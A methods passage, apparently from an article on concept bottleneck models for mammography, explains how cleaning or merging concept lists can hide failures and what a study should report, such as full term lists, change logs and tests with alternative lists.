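Controls should stay out of the main score. Pooling all 170 terms in the table would give a match rate of 52%. Deleting only the 29 controls that didn't match would raise it to 63%, but 11 false matches would still count as successes.

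### What cleaning can hide

The most serious objection to cleaning a concept list is that it can remove evidence of failure. The learnability filter in Label-free CBM is designed to delete every term the model couldn't learn well enough. That is reasonable for building a classifier, but researchers can't use the surviving terms to measure how many concepts the model can learn. Similarly, a researcher who dropped "architectural distortion" because the network never matched it would hide a gap that matters to patients.

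Removing a term also doesn't remove its influence, as Enouen and Galhotra found with the backgrounds of bird pictures. A bottleneck without "peri-implant fluid" could still use whatever image feature produced that term's score, labeled as a more plausible concept.

The best protection is to write the rules before running the network, apply them to every term, and base them only on what the terms mean and what the images can show. The network's score for a term should never be a reason to delete it. If researchers find a problem only after running the network, they can still fix it, but they should check the matched terms as thoroughly as the missed ones and publish both versions of the concept set.

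Merging similar phrases can also hide differences that matter a great deal to a patient. Kaplan and Aydemir cite studies in which 50% to 70% of fine linear or branching calcifications were malignant, against roughly 7% to 29% of amorphous and some other suspicious types. A list that merged them all into "suspicious calcification" would lose that difference. The ACR merged terms more carefully. It folded "punctate" into "round" because both describe round particles and measuring such small ones isn't practical, but it kept the suspicious types separate.

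Two terms should be merged only if any image that fits one would also fit the other, and if doctors would act the same way on both. A cosine similarity threshold can't determine whether these conditions hold. When the second condition is in doubt, linking the terms under a common parent is safer, because a reader can combine the narrow terms later but can't split a merged one.

Disagreement between experts is harder to remove, and a single agreed label may only hide it. If two radiologists often disagree about architectural distortion, a network that contradicts one of them isn't necessarily wrong. The dataset should therefore include each radiologist's answer. The share of radiologists who saw the finding can serve as its presence value, and comparing the network with each radiologist separately shows whether it disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

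Experts can also disagree about the list itself, as "saline" shows. Researchers can run the analysis both ways and see whether the answer changes, so they don't have to resolve every such dispute.

### What a study should report

Researchers should first publish the complete list of concepts, in the exact wording the text encoder received, with the views, dates and type of data each term needs. The list can be long, because the limit of about 32 concepts applies only to a single explanation.

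A second file should record every change to the list: which terms the researcher merged or dropped, the name given to each merged group, the reason for each change, and whether the decision came before or after the results. Someone who disagrees with a merge can then undo it and recalculate.

Results need a separate denominator for each group, as in the table of invented data. "60 of 100 scored terms and 11 of 40 controls" is much more informative than "71 concepts learned". The scored terms should also be split into broad and narrow subtotals, so that one finding with a dozen subtypes doesn't dominate the count.

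Finally, the study should repeat its main result with at least one other list. An irrelevant list tests whether the terms matter at all, and Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant with irrelevant lists should become standard practice for bottleneck models. A second relevant list, written for the same purpose by another expert or language model, tests whether the particular wording matters. Tapli and colleagues also offer an entropy score for lists, though duplicates hardly change it.

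Oikarinen and colleagues did the second kind of test for ImageNet by having GPT-3 write the terms again. After filtering, the new list had 4,380 terms, compared with 4,523 in the original, and accuracy was practically the same at 71.9%. But the explanations for individual pictures used noticeably different concepts and weights, so the result would have looked stable if only accuracy had been reported. For the repaired mammography list, it is useful to compare results term by term. If "calcification" matches under both lists and "amorphous calcification" under only one, there are good grounds for claiming the first, but the second should be left open.
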